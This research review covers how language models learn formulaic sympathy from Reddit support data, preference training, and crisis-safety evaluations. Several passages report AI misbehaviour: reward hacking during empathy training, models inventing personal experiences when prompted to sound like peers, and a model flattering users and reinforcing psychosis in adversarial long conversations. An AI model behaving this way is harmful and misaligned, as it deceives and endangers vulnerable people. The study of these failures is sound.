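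None of the three projects tested whether a model had learned a community's norms. The r/SuicideWatch rules would make such a test fairly easy. Moderators could read replies from LLUMI and the original Mistral model, without knowing which was which, and mark any they would remove. If they marked fewer of LLUMI's, that would be much better evidence that it had learned the norms than a high empathy rating from someone who has never used the forum.

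In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) approached norms more directly, without votes. Their method represents each reply as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. A new reply in an area dense with replies that the community accepted in similar conversations becomes the preferred one in a DPO pair, and a reply from a sparser area becomes the rejected one. They tested this on several communities, including support forums for eating disorders, and report that annotators, experts and model judges preferred the results to those of ordinary fine-tuning or prompting.

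This is a more promising way to learn what is normal on a forum, but normal replies aren't necessarily good. Gerard and Volkova warn against treating acceptance as endorsement, because it also reflects who has power in a community and who takes part. On an eating disorder forum, members might accept encouragement to lose weight. On a grief forum, "I'm so sorry for your loss" would probably lie in one of the densest areas.

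The evidence that models picked up the forums' tone is weakest. LLUMI learned from real comments but wrote much more formally than the people who posted them. Gemma's tone moved closer to that of text GPT-4.1 had written. The RedditESS model may have learned to sound more like a forum member, but the preference test didn't measure this.

Researchers could test what votes contribute by training a second model on LLUMI's pairs of human comments, with the preferred comment in each pair chosen at random. If people rated this model and the original equally, ranking the comments by votes had made no difference that they could notice. Seekers who agreed to take part could also compare the two models' replies to their own posts.

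## Why models learn stock sympathy

A chatbot's sympathy can be formulaic in its wording, with stock phrases like "I'm so sorry for your loss", or in its structure. Suppose a chatbot tells the woman with the voicemail, "I'm so sorry about your dad. It makes sense that you went back to work so soon, when the house is so quiet. You could save a copy of his voicemail, or talk to a grief counsellor." Most of this reply is specific to her post. But if the same chatbot tells a man who has lost his job that it is sorry, that his anger makes sense and that he could update his CV, it is following a *response template*, a fixed order of supportive moves that recurs even when the wording changes.

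A program that counts repeated words will find stock phrases but can miss templates. Models can learn to use either by imitating forum replies, by being trained to score higher on empathy, or by being trained on what people say they prefer.

### Copying the most common reply

Suppose 30% of the replies in a training set open with "I'm sorry", and 70 other, more specific openings account for 1% each. A model that can't tell the posts apart does best in supervised fine-tuning by learning those percentages. If it then always writes the most likely opening, it writes "I'm sorry" every time, even though 70% of the replies it learned from open with something else.

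Reading the post well can prevent this. Suppose there are 70 equally common kinds of post, and for each kind, 70% of repliers use an opening specific to it and 30% say "I'm sorry". A model that recognises the kind of post will choose the specific opening. But partial understanding may not be enough. If the model can only narrow the post down to three kinds, each of the three specific openings has a probability of about 23%, so "I'm sorry" is still the most likely at 30%.

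Even a model that understands a post perfectly can still favor stock sympathy if supporters notice different things. One stranger might begin with the woman's voicemail, another with the quiet house and a third with the people who praise her. If ten good openings share the 70% equally, each gets 7%, and "I'm sorry" is again the most likely opening.

Sampling helps because the model picks an opening at random according to the probabilities, so it starts with "I'm sorry" 30% of the time, as people do. If those probabilities reflect what she wrote, the other 70% of its openings will suit her. Otherwise, most of them will suit somebody else, and "I'm sorry" would have been better. But many systems sample at a low "temperature", which favours likely choices. At a temperature of 0.5, the system squares each probability and rescales the results, which raises "I'm sorry" from 30% to 93% in the original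 example.

Real models choose one word at a time, so the numbers are only illustrative. But something similar happened with DialoGPT, an early chatbot model trained on Reddit conversations. *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared DialoGPT with a new system and noted that DialoGPT's replies followed patterns like "I'm sorry you... I hope you...". Nobody had rewarded DialoGPT for empathy, so the obvious explanation is that it was imitating the Reddit conversations.

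### Training towards an empathy score

In 2023, Yeh and colleagues trained four chatbots on RED, their collection of Reddit conversations. The models were small by today's standards, but they clearly show what can happen when an empathy classifier influences training.

The simplest, EmoPrepend, received a label for the emotion in the conversation along with the text. MEED first predicted what emotion or intention its reply should have, such as sympathising or questioning, and then wrote a reply to match. EPIMEED was MEED with scores from the EPITOME classifier as extra input. EPIMEED+ also used those scores to change the loss:

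loss = sum over all words of s × r × (−log p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the word that came next. The value of s is 1 for the supporter's words and 0 for the seeker's, so the model learns only to write replies. The new part is r, the empathy score that EPITOME's classifier gives to that stretch of text. Words with a higher score count more, and on a literal reading of the formula, words with a score of 0 don't count at all.

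If a supporter wrote "I'm so sorry. Save a copy of that voicemail before you change phones", the model would learn from the apology but not from the advice. In the example with 70 openings, doubling the weight of "I'm sorry" would raise its learned share from 30% to 46% (0.6 out of 1.3).

To compare the four chatbots, crowdworkers sorted their replies to 200 posts into "Good", "Okay" and "Bad", according to how empathetically appropriate they were:

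| | EPITOME score (out of 6) | Good | Bad | Average length in tokens | Different words as a share of all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoPrepend | 1.73 | 52% | 26% | 17 | 0.032 |
| MEED | 1.40 | 83% | 0% | 10 | 0.062 |
| EPIMEED | 1.38 | 74% | 0% | 10 | 0.049 |
| EPIMEED+ | 2.71 | 42% | 31% | 41 | 0.004 |

EPIMEED+ had by far the highest empathy score and the fewest "Good" ratings. The same classifier shaped the training, so the score isn't independent evidence of empathy. Longer replies also have more chances to earn points.

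Yeh and colleagues blame repetition for the poor ratings. When someone wrote about a rift with a best friend, EPIMEED+ offered to talk or listen in three consecutive sentences and then added "You're not alone." EPIMEED+ wrote about four times as much as MEED, but its share of different words was 16 times lower, so it must have used only about a quarter as many different words in total. Longer texts have a lower share of different words, but length can't explain a gap this large.

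MEED's reply to someone whose cat had died was "I'm sorry for your loss." Raters evidently didn't mind short replies like this, but their ratings don't show that they preferred stock phrases, since MEED had the most varied vocabulary of the four models and a ten-word reply gives a rater little to object to. MEED could also misread a post, as when it replied to someone who had fallen out with a best friend, "How long have you been together?"

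If a classifier's score depends little on the post, a model can raise that score just by adding sympathetic words, which is much easier than working out what is particular about the poster's situation.

### Rewarding other qualities as well

Sharma, Lin and colleagues expected this problem when they built PARTNER, which revises a peer supporter's draft by adding or replacing sentences. They warned that a system could "solve" the task by turning every reply into something like "That must have been really hard for you". They trained PARTNER with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes a text, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. The reward combined four things:

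- the gain in EPITOME score over the original draft
- fluency, measured by how probable another language model finds the text
- how well a new sentence goes with the rest of the reply
- how closely the post and the reply predict each other

The last part is meant to discourage stock phrases. A reader could guess much of the woman's post from the reply about work, but not from "I understand how you feel".

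PARTNER raised the average empathy score by 1.64 points. MIME, an earlier chatbot that mirrors the user's emotion, raised it by 1.21, but its language was far more repetitive. The ratio of different word pairs to total words was 0.38 for PARTNER and 0.02 for MIME. One of MIME's replies was "That is awful, i am sorry to hear that. I hope you feel better."

PARTNER's replies are probably varied in large part because it edits a person's draft and keeps many of that person's words, whereas MIME ignored the draft and wrote a new reply. The results don't suggest that the reward for specificity increased variety. When Sharma and colleagues removed that reward, the variety of word pairs stayed the same (0.39), and so did their measure of specificity. Judges with clinical psychology training preferred the version trained with the reward for empathy, but only about 55% of the time.

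Reinforcement learning made PARTNER slightly more repetitive. Before that stage, the model's variety score was 0.42 and its empathy gain was 0.75. The training reduced variety by about a tenth but more than doubled the empathy gain, which seems a reasonable trade if the empathy score can be trusted.

Later projects had the same problem. *PEER* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved emotional support but made replies increasingly repetitive late in training, so the team reduced the reward for replies that resembled each other or the earlier conversation. *Empathy-R1* (2025) included common generic sentences among the bad examples used to train its reward model, the program that scores replies. In *Echo-N1* (2025), one kind of reward model led to severe *reward hacking*, in which the model being trained scores highly without doing what its developers wanted.

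Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, measured how often models repeat supportive tactics, such as validating, advising or asking, from one message to the next. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in two ways. One version received a reward only for quality, from a model trained on preferences between counselling replies. The other also received a reward for using different tactics from those in the previous message. A language model judged the empathy of the results:

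| | Empathy (1 to 5) | Chance of repeating a tactic | Tactics per reply (out of 10) | Words per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.75 | 57% | 4.7 | 75 |
| Quality reward | 4.62 | 67% | 6.6 | 205 |
| Quality and novelty rewards | 4.67 | 42% | 4.7 | 170 |

The quality reward improved empathy but also increased repetition, because the model learned to write long replies that used most of the ten tactics every time. Even a model that picked an average of 6.6 tactics at random for each reply would repeat a given tactic about 66% of the time. In this test, adding the novelty reward removed the habit without lowering the empathy score.

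### The template behind chatbots' replies

The ten tactics come from Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*. The tactics are expressing one's own emotion, validating the seeker's feelings, paraphrasing what the seeker said, encouraging, informing, suggesting another way to see the situation, sharing something about oneself, advising, offering personal help and asking questions. The researchers labelled each phrase of a reply with a tactic, so they could see how many tactics the reply used and in what order.

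The first study used 101 Reddit posts. Three models answered each post, and 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote a total of 290 replies. The second study used 1,000 other Reddit posts and three newer models. Its human replies were the comments of at least 100 words that had the most votes on each post. People labelled the tactics in the first study, and a language model labelled them in the second.

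The researchers then looked for a sequence that described as many of the models' replies as possible. The sequence they found may begin with an expression of emotion. Paraphrasing and validation follow in any order, and then advice, information and more paraphrasing. After that, various kinds of reassurance alternate with further advice.

The chatbot's reply to the woman at the start of this section follows this order. It says sorry, validates her decision, paraphrases what she said about the house and gives advice. The stranger's story about a mother's phone number doesn't fit because the template doesn't include self-disclosure. "I'm so sorry for your loss. Stay strong" is made up entirely of stock phrases, but it doesn't fit either because it doesn't validate or paraphrase anything.

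| | Psychology graduates | Models, first study | Reddit comments | Models, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that match the first part of the template | 61% | 88–92% | 12% | 62–88% |
| Replies that match the full template | 40% | 83–90% | 6% | 60–83% |
| Share of a matching reply that the full template covers | 82% | 85–92% | 90% | 81–91% |

The template is looser than these percentages suggest. Tactics can repeat and change places within each part, and the count includes short replies that fit an earlier part completely, so two matching replies can look quite different. The researchers also designed the template around the first study's replies, which makes the second study the fairer test. The match rate there was lower but still high for models and very low for people on Reddit.

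### Why imitation of Reddit can't explain it

Models could have learned the template by imitating people, even though it is rare on Reddit. Suppose a reply involves five independent choices, and at each one 58% of people do the same thing. Only about 7% of people will make the common choice all five times, but a model that always makes the most likely choice will do so in every reply.

Self-disclosure is better evidence of whether models exaggerate common habits. It appeared in 68.2% of the Reddit comments, so a model that exaggerated them would tell personal stories in an even larger share of its replies. The models in the first study never told any. Developers may well have trained them not to, since a chatbot's personal stories would be false.

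The absence of stories doesn't explain the whole difference either. About 32% of the Reddit comments contained no self-disclosure. Even if every comment that matched the template were in that group, only a fifth of the group would have matched, compared with 60% to 83% of the models' replies. The models seem to have learned an order of tactics that is uncommon on Reddit, even in comments without self-disclosure.

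The psychology graduates came closer, with 40%. Professional training may teach people to acknowledge feelings before giving advice, and models have been trained on plenty of text by professionals. But Gueorguieva and colleagues couldn't rule out that some of the graduates used AI, which would also raise the match. The graduates were also told to write as a close friend, while the models in the first study had to write "an appropriate and empathic response" as a peer supporter in 100 to 150 words. A model asked to reply as a friend might have followed the template less closely.

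### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the template is one reason people rate models' replies as more empathetic than human ones. They think it probably comes from how models compress and reproduce patterns in their training data. In their first study, 500 participants rated the empathy of replies without knowing who had written them. The models' replies averaged 4.14 to 4.20 out of 5, and the psychology graduates' averaged 3.71. Length can't explain the gap, because the graduates' replies were on average as long as those of the wordiest model. The researchers didn't collect ratings for the Reddit comments, so the study doesn't show that people prefer the template to what forum members write.

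The study also doesn't show that the template caused the higher ratings, since the models' replies differed from the graduates' in other ways, such as polish. The researchers could help settle this by comparing the ratings of the roughly 117 graduates' replies that matched the template with those of the roughly 173 that didn't.

Wherever the template came from, preference training could make it nearly universal if people prefer it even slightly. Suppose raters choose a templated reply over any other kind 60% of the time. The DPO loss is lowest when the model's preference matches the raters', which requires:

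β × log(change in relative probability) = log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

With β at 0.1, the logarithm has to be 4.05, so the templated reply must become about 58 times as likely relative to the others. If 10% of the model's replies followed the template before training, about 87% would follow it afterwards. The other replies, which four raters in ten preferred, would fall from 90% to about 13%.

In practice, training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and a higher β makes the change smaller. With β at 0.5, the share would rise only from 10% to 20%. The calculation also assumes that raters have the same preference whatever the post is about. If they preferred the template for work problems but not for bereavement, a model that could distinguish the two could learn to favor the template only for work problems.

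### Newer models

The models that Gueorguieva and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier. Chi and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 on almost 3,000 Reddit posts, and its replies usually contained the same tactics. Each of three ways of soothing someone, such as validating their feelings, appeared in 80% to 93% of replies, and each of three ways of reframing a situation appeared in 68% to 85%. Chi and colleagues didn't record the order of the tactics, so we can't tell from their study whether GPT-5.6 follows the same template.

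GPT-5.6 did adapt somewhat. It soothed people more when they were venting than when they wanted advice (a difference of 0.58 standard deviations), even though the researchers had excluded posts that used the word "venting" or "advice". Its replies may combine nearly the same elements each time, in varying amounts.

Training a language model doesn't inevitably produce a template of sympathy followed by solutions. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) compared models' replies to a woman who had cooked an anniversary dinner for her husband. He came home late without a present, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of solutions. Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, pointed out the hurtful contrast between how he had treated the two dates. Doubao, Kimi and Gemini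 also scored far higher than GPT-5 for natural expression. However, a single well-chosen example can't show how often Doubao does better.

### Positivity in the wrong place

A reassuring formula can do harm if it plays down what someone is going through. Almajed and ALdayel (2025), in *Incongruent Positivity*, looked for replies that were dismissive ("Stop overthinking"), that minimised the problem ("Everyone goes through this") or that were unrealistically hopeful. They took 379 posts from forums about grief and stress, which they called severe, and 366 from forums for general and relationship advice, which they called mild. They then compared the highest-ranked human reply with one from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model:

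| | Severe, people | Severe, model | Mild, people | Mild, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissive | 7.0% | 15.4% | not stated | not stated |
| Minimising | 26.8% | 33.0% | 56.8% | 19.4% |
| Unrealistic | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.1% |

People minimised mild problems much more often than the model did, but they minimised serious problems less often than mild ones, while the model minimised serious problems more often. Annotators also judged which of the two replies to each post offered more emotional relief. They chose the model's reply for 66% of the mild posts and the human reply for 50% of the severe ones. For another 21% of the severe posts, they judged that neither reply offered any relief.

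The evidence on severe posts is weak. Annotators agreed poorly about misplaced positivity for these posts (kappa 0.31, compared with 0.88 for mild posts). The paper also states that only 20% of the model's replies to severe posts were free of misplaced positivity. That can't be right if the figures in the table are, because they imply that the three faults together affected at most 49% of those replies. The model has one billion parameters, so its replies are a poor guide to what a leading chatbot would tell someone in mourning.

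Almajed and ALdayel also fine-tuned two somewhat larger models on replies from EPITOME's dataset. Models trained on replies with "strong" emotional reactions minimised more than those trained on replies without any. Minimising appeared in 62% of one model's replies to mild posts and 53% of the other's replies to severe posts.

The choice of examples may explain why emotional replies would teach a model to play problems down. The "strong" set had 1,047 pairs and combined those labelled weak and strong in EPITOME. EPITOME's Reddit data has 899 weak pairs and 148 strong ones, which also total 1,047. So about 86% of the "strong" examples were probably replies at the level of "Everything will be fine", and the models may simply have learned to say that. The minimising was detected by a classifier with an F1 of only 0.52, so the exact percentages of minimising replies are unreliable.

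### Whether a template that people like is a problem

Gueorguieva and colleagues say they mean "templated" as a description, not a criticism. They suggest that models may have found an effective way to express empathy, one that people could learn from. The woman with the voicemail would read only the reply to her own post, so if it mentions the quiet house and comforts her, it doesn't matter to her that thousands of other replies are built the same way. Part of the template is also sensible, because most people would rather have their feelings acknowledged before they receive advice.

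This defence is strongest for a single reply. Someone who confides in a chatbot every evening will see the pattern repeatedly, and Gueorguieva and colleagues expect it to become noticeable after several conversations. Zhan and colleagues found that repetition is also common within conversations. In real emotional conversations, three older models repeated a tactic from one message in the next 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 27% for human supporters in a separate set of conversations. The models' messages were probably longer, which would explain some of the difference, but a model was also much more likely to use a tactic if it had just used it than if it hadn't.

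There is less evidence that users mind. In 69 conversations, people whose chatbot repeated itself more were less willing to use it again, but the correlation was modest (−0.29). It was the only significant result among the eight tested, and it would no longer be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), by contrast, found that people who talked to an assigned AI system over three weeks felt slightly more understood by it as time went on. This happened with both a neutral system and a sycophantic one, which tends to agree with and flatter the user, but the increase was steeper with the sycophantic one. So familiarity doesn't necessarily make people feel less understood, at least within three weeks. But people with the sycophantic system became less satisfied with their real-world social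 interactions than the neutral group did. The study didn't measure templates, so it can't show whether people noticed a pattern and liked it anyway.

Stock sympathy can be boring, but a more serious problem is that it can fail to fit what the person needs. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that someone may first need reassurance, later want to feel understood and only then be ready for practical guidance. A reward that applies the same criteria to every message encourages a model to offer the same mix of reassurance, understanding and guidance throughout the conversation.

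The template also leaves out questions, which are the easiest way to find out what someone needs. In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, only 1% to 11% of each model's replies contained a question, while 89% to 99% gave advice. The woman might want help saving the recording, or for someone to ask what her father says in it.

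## What forum replies leave out for an AI

A peer supporter usually replies once, in public, and can draw on personal experience. A chatbot has no such experience, and it talks in private for as long as the user wants. Some replies depend on who writes them and where, so a chatbot that copied a good forum reply word for word might still give the wrong answer.

### When an AI claims the same experience

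People who reply on support forums often write about their own lives, so forum data contains many sentences that an AI can't honestly write. For example, "I lost my mum two years ago" helps a grieving reader because it is true, but it would be false coming from a chatbot.

Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, studied support for people caring for a relative with dementia. They collected comments from r/Alzheimers and from ALZConnected, a forum hosted by the Alzheimer's Association, and had three language models answer posts from the same forums as a peer would. Words like "I" and "my" made up 4.2% of the human comments, compared with 1.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies, 0.9% of MedGemma's and 0.2% of GPT-4o-mini's.

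Pronoun counts can't identify false claims, so the researchers also read 637 of the models' replies. They found that the replies often served the same emotional purpose as a personal story, such as making guilt seem normal, but left the experience vague or made one up. The models were told to sound like peers, so ordinary chatbots probably do this less often.

A chatbot can't truthfully tell a carer's story as its own, and how much a reply loses without the first person depends on what the story was for. If a carer writes, "We put a bell on the front door after Dad got out twice," a chatbot can write "Some families put a bell on the front door" with little loss. "I resented my mother and hated myself for it" could become "Many carers feel resentment," which is still reassuring but no longer a personal admission. "Two years on, I can look at her photographs again" loses nearly everything,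 because the point is that this particular person reached that stage.

For the woman with the voicemail, an honest version might be "Many people keep a number or a message long after they can bear to use it." Goel and colleagues recommend open validation of this kind, real carers' stories with a clear source, and referral to human peers when someone needs lived experience. But using real stories raises the problem of consent again. The stranger shared the story of her mother's phone number with one grieving woman, and the stranger might not want a company to repeat it to thousands of people.

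Deleting self-disclosures from the training data would remove the whole reply about the phone number but keep "I'm so sorry for your loss. Stay strong." As a result, sympathy would rise from 11.3% to 13.7% of the sentences in Welivita and Pu's peer replies.

Peers sound like peers partly because of their vocabulary, which a model can learn. *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026) drew on the views of peer specialists, who use their own experience of mental health problems to support others. The specialists noticed that models tend to write "patient" and "compliance" where peer workers prefer "service user" and "choice". Forum text might help, although people on Reddit don't necessarily talk like peer specialists either.

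### Asking, waiting and ending

The woman who wrote the post might want to talk about her father, or she might want her colleagues to stop praising her. A supporter in a conversation can ask her which. Liu and colleagues organised ESConv, their dataset of longer conversations, around three stages: exploring the problem, comforting the person and helping them to act. They warn that a suggestion like going for a walk can be offensive, or even harmful, if the supporter hasn't explored the problem first.

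They adapted these stages from a counselling model whose middle stage is "insight", in which the helper leads someone to a new understanding of themselves. They replaced it with comforting, because reinterpreting a person's feelings is difficult and risky for inexperienced supporters. The reply about work being "the one place that isn't quiet" reinterprets the poster's feelings in one message, without checking, and happens to fit what she wrote. A model trained on replies like this can learn to offer an interpretation, but a post-reply pair doesn't show what to do if she answers, "No, that's not it."

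In ESConv, help-seekers rated the supporter's messages during each conversation. The average rose from 4.03 out of 5 in the first third to 4.44 in the last. Supporters may have become more useful as they learned more. But the rise could also reflect which conversations were kept, since unhappy help-seekers may have left early and the dataset excludes conversations with fewer than 16 messages.

RED, the large Reddit dataset, includes some longer exchanges, but forum threads usually end when somebody stops writing. They therefore probably contain few examples of how to close a conversation with someone who is still upset. Forum replies are also slower, so the seeker may have slept or rung a friend by the time a peer answers. A chatbot answers within seconds, at any hour, and normally continues until the user stops.

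Models seem to do worse in longer conversations. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in 86% of longer test conversations. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on conversations about suicide and self-harm. The average score was 74.2% when the user wrote one message and 68.5% when the user wrote several. In both cases, the longer tests may have been harder, so these gaps don't show that models get worse as a conversation goes on.

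It is also hard to identify where a conversation goes wrong. When clinicians labelled each turn in some of the DistressBench conversations, their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.03), compared with 0.64 for the final replies to the same conversations. Turn-by-turn labels for long Reddit threads would probably have the same problem.

### Suicide risk and delusions

A stranger on r/SuicideWatch can be kind without knowing how to judge whether someone is in immediate danger. Kind replies therefore don't show an AI how to assess suicide risk or refer a person to the right service. Choosing replies by votes doesn't solve this, because most voters don't have that expertise either.

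Some harmless-looking replies may also be dangerous for particular people. Welivita and Pu warn that "You're not alone" may comfort someone with depression but harm someone with paranoia, a point they credit to R. Tatman. A man who believes strangers are watching him through the walls might take the reply as confirmation that they are. An annotator who looked only at the reply would see nothing wrong with it.

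The warning is plausible, but Welivita and Pu don't test it, and developers haven't ruled the phrase out. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample reply to a user who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. In it, ChatGPT takes the person's fear seriously, explains that no aircraft can do this and suggests people to talk to. Near the end it says, "You are not alone in this conversation." The words "in this conversation" narrow the meaning, and the earlier correction may help, but whether someone in that state would find the sentence reassuring is a clinical question.

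DistressBench gives a better idea of what models lack in a crisis. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations. They also set the criteria for a good reply to each one, mostly by revising and adding to a language model's draft. A panel of three language models then judged which criteria each reply met. These are the results for the main kinds of criteria:

| | Median model | Best model |
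|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Practical resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The low score for disclaimers is partly a product of the test, because the drafting instructions put a disclaimer criterion in every conversation. The score for de-escalation is more worrying. Models are much worse at calming a crisis, which untrained supporters have never learned to do, than at showing compassion, which forum replies have plenty of. Training on more forum replies would therefore mostly improve what models already do fairly well.

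In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step that clinicians had specified for getting help. Rein and colleagues checked 200 of these cases and found that the model usually gave incomplete or generic guidance. It offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and none in the other 5.5%.

The researchers also showed models one of their own replies that had failed a criterion alongside another reply that met it. In cases making up 85% of the weight that models had lost, they didn't choose the reply that met the criterion as the better message, but could identify it once they were told the criterion. So the models could usually recognise what the clinicians wanted, but didn't prefer it. This may be partly because they preferred their own writing, since they chose their own reply in 92.8% of comparisons between replies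 of similar length. The test can't show whether the models or the clinicians were right. Longer replies also tended to score higher, and the best model fell to seventh place after an adjustment for length.

Long conversations can also reinforce delusions. Rein and colleagues published 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make a small Google model behave badly. The model reinforced psychosis in ten of them and showed flattery or undue agreement in 15. These counts do not estimate how often ordinary users see such behaviour. A separate clinical evaluation of 810 AI chatbot conversations found that the chatbots frequently amplified users' psychological vulnerabilities, according to GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (2026).

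Privacy adds to the risk because nobody else can see what the chatbot writes. On a forum, another member can contradict a bad reply and a moderator can remove it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. The article doesn't show that the chatbot caused her death, and people hide such thoughts from their families with or without AI. But a chatbot may be the only one able to encourage someone to tell another person, a responsibility that a supporter in a public thread seldom has alone.

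### People who don't post on Reddit

Most of these datasets come from people who write in English, chose to describe their distress in public and received at least one reply. Many people talk to a chatbot because they wouldn't post about their distress in public. Goel and colleagues note that carers may hesitate to disclose guilt, resentment or exhaustion because they fear seeming selfish. A model trained on forum posts learns only from carers who overcame that hesitation.

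Heo, Jin and Jo (2026), in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, compared seekers on Reddit with clients in transcripts of spoken counselling. Reddit seekers tended to write plainly and briefly, and they varied in how much they revealed. The clients used more words but revealed less about themselves. Some of this must be because speech differs from writing. Still, a chatbot trained on Reddit exchanges, where people often get to the point quickly, may give up too early on someone who takes longer.

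Reddit also sorts people by topic, so an identity is often the subject of a post in the data, while in a private conversation it may just be a detail. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026) gives the example of someone who mentions their sexual orientation while describing distress about work, without connecting the two. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her wife is tired of hearing about her manager. A model trained on posts from LGBTQ forums might respond as if the manager were homophobic, although her complaint may have nothing to do with her sexual orientation.

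Location matters most in a crisis. The number 988 reaches a crisis line in the United States but is useless to someone in Japan. DistressBench doesn't solve this problem, because it is also in English and assumes American services. Welivita and Pu acknowledge that their English-only dataset may add to the bias towards English in language technology.

### What developers use for conversations about distress

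Developers describe a process that involves clinicians far more than forum datasets do. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour in conversations about psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional dependence on AI. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating models' answers or giving advice. OpenAI doesn't mention forum replies as examples of good answers, although it has a licence to use Reddit's data.

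Clinicians know more about risk than crowdworkers do, but their labels also involve a lot of judgment. OpenAI's clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If half the answers were undesirable, that would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54, which is no better than the agreement in several of the Reddit projects.

The clinicians found that an October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o in difficult conversations about serious mental health symptoms, and 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's automatic tests showed a much larger gain for serious mental health symptoms. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92%, which means 89% fewer undesirable answers. The two results aren't directly comparable because the automatic tests compared the new version with an earlier GPT-5, not with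 GPT-4o, but the difference is still a reason to be careful with the automatic scores.

Developers also add safeguards around the model. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had begun sending some conversations showing signs of acute distress to models that reason longer before answering, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. A Reddit post and its reply can't teach a model to use earlier warning signs, because they show only one message from a person who may have posted something much more alarming the week before.

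OpenAI reported that its changes improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it didn't publish the underlying rates. The rise could have been from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

Anthropic trains Claude using people's preferences between answers and data based on its own idea of Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts. A separate classifier looks for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and can trigger a banner with crisis services. The services come from ThroughLine, which maintains a network covering more than 170 countries, so a user in Britain sees Samaritans instead of an American number. Here are some of Anthropic's results from late 2025:

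| Appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer conversations about suicide or self-harm | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation about mental health struggles | 36% | 73% | 91% |
| Changing course after possible flattery or undue agreement | not given | 16.5% | 10% |

In the last two tests, the model had to continue a conversation that an older Claude model had begun. The result in the last row may be less alarming than it looks, because Anthropic hadn't selected conversations in which the older model had behaved badly, and many may have needed little correction. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 37% because Anthropic had trained it to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive. Anthropic attributes the low scores to a trade-off between warmth and pushing back. Forum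 data could make that trade-off worse, since it contains a lot of sympathy and, on well-moderated forums, little disagreement.

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released in 2026, handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than their predecessors. It largely fixed this by changing the system prompt, the instructions Claude receives before a conversation on Anthropic's website. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again reported mixed safety results and better handling of harmful requests with those instructions. Other companies' apps can run the same model with different instructions, so this kind of fix may not protect their users.

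Common Sense Media, which assesses technology for families, tested how Claude responds to teenagers, although Anthropic requires users to be adults. It found that Claude offered crisis resources when a user showed signs of suicidal thinking, but couldn't reliably judge when to give information, when to listen and when to refer someone elsewhere.

### Helping human supporters to write

Forum data is safer to use when a person decides what to send. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested one such system, HAILEY, in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*. HAILEY suggests changes to a supporter's draft, such as replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!", and the supporter can accept, rewrite or ignore them. If the draft includes a story about the supporter's mother, the story is still true because the person sending it is the one whose mother it describes.

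The researchers ran a trial with 300 supporters from TalkLife and randomly chose half of them to have HAILEY's help available. Everyone received some basic training in empathy and then wrote replies to ten real posts. The trial took place outside TalkLife, so no seeker received the replies, and the researchers excluded posts about suicide and self-harm.

Other TalkLife users who compared the replies considered the one written with HAILEY more empathetic 46.9% of the time and the one written without it 37.4% of the time, and rated the rest equal. An automatic empathy score rose by 19.6%, from 1.48 to 1.77 out of 6. The human ratings are better evidence because the researchers designed HAILEY to make the kinds of changes that raise this score. With ties left out, the human ratings favor HAILEY by about 56% to 44%, a modest benefit.

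The gain was larger for participants who reported having trouble writing replies. They scored 38.9% higher with HAILEY (1.74) than without it (1.25). But the researchers asked about this after the writing task, so using HAILEY may have changed who felt they had struggled. The result for people new to peer support is more reliable because they reported their experience at the start. Their scores were 33.7% higher with HAILEY, compared with 12.5% for experienced supporters.

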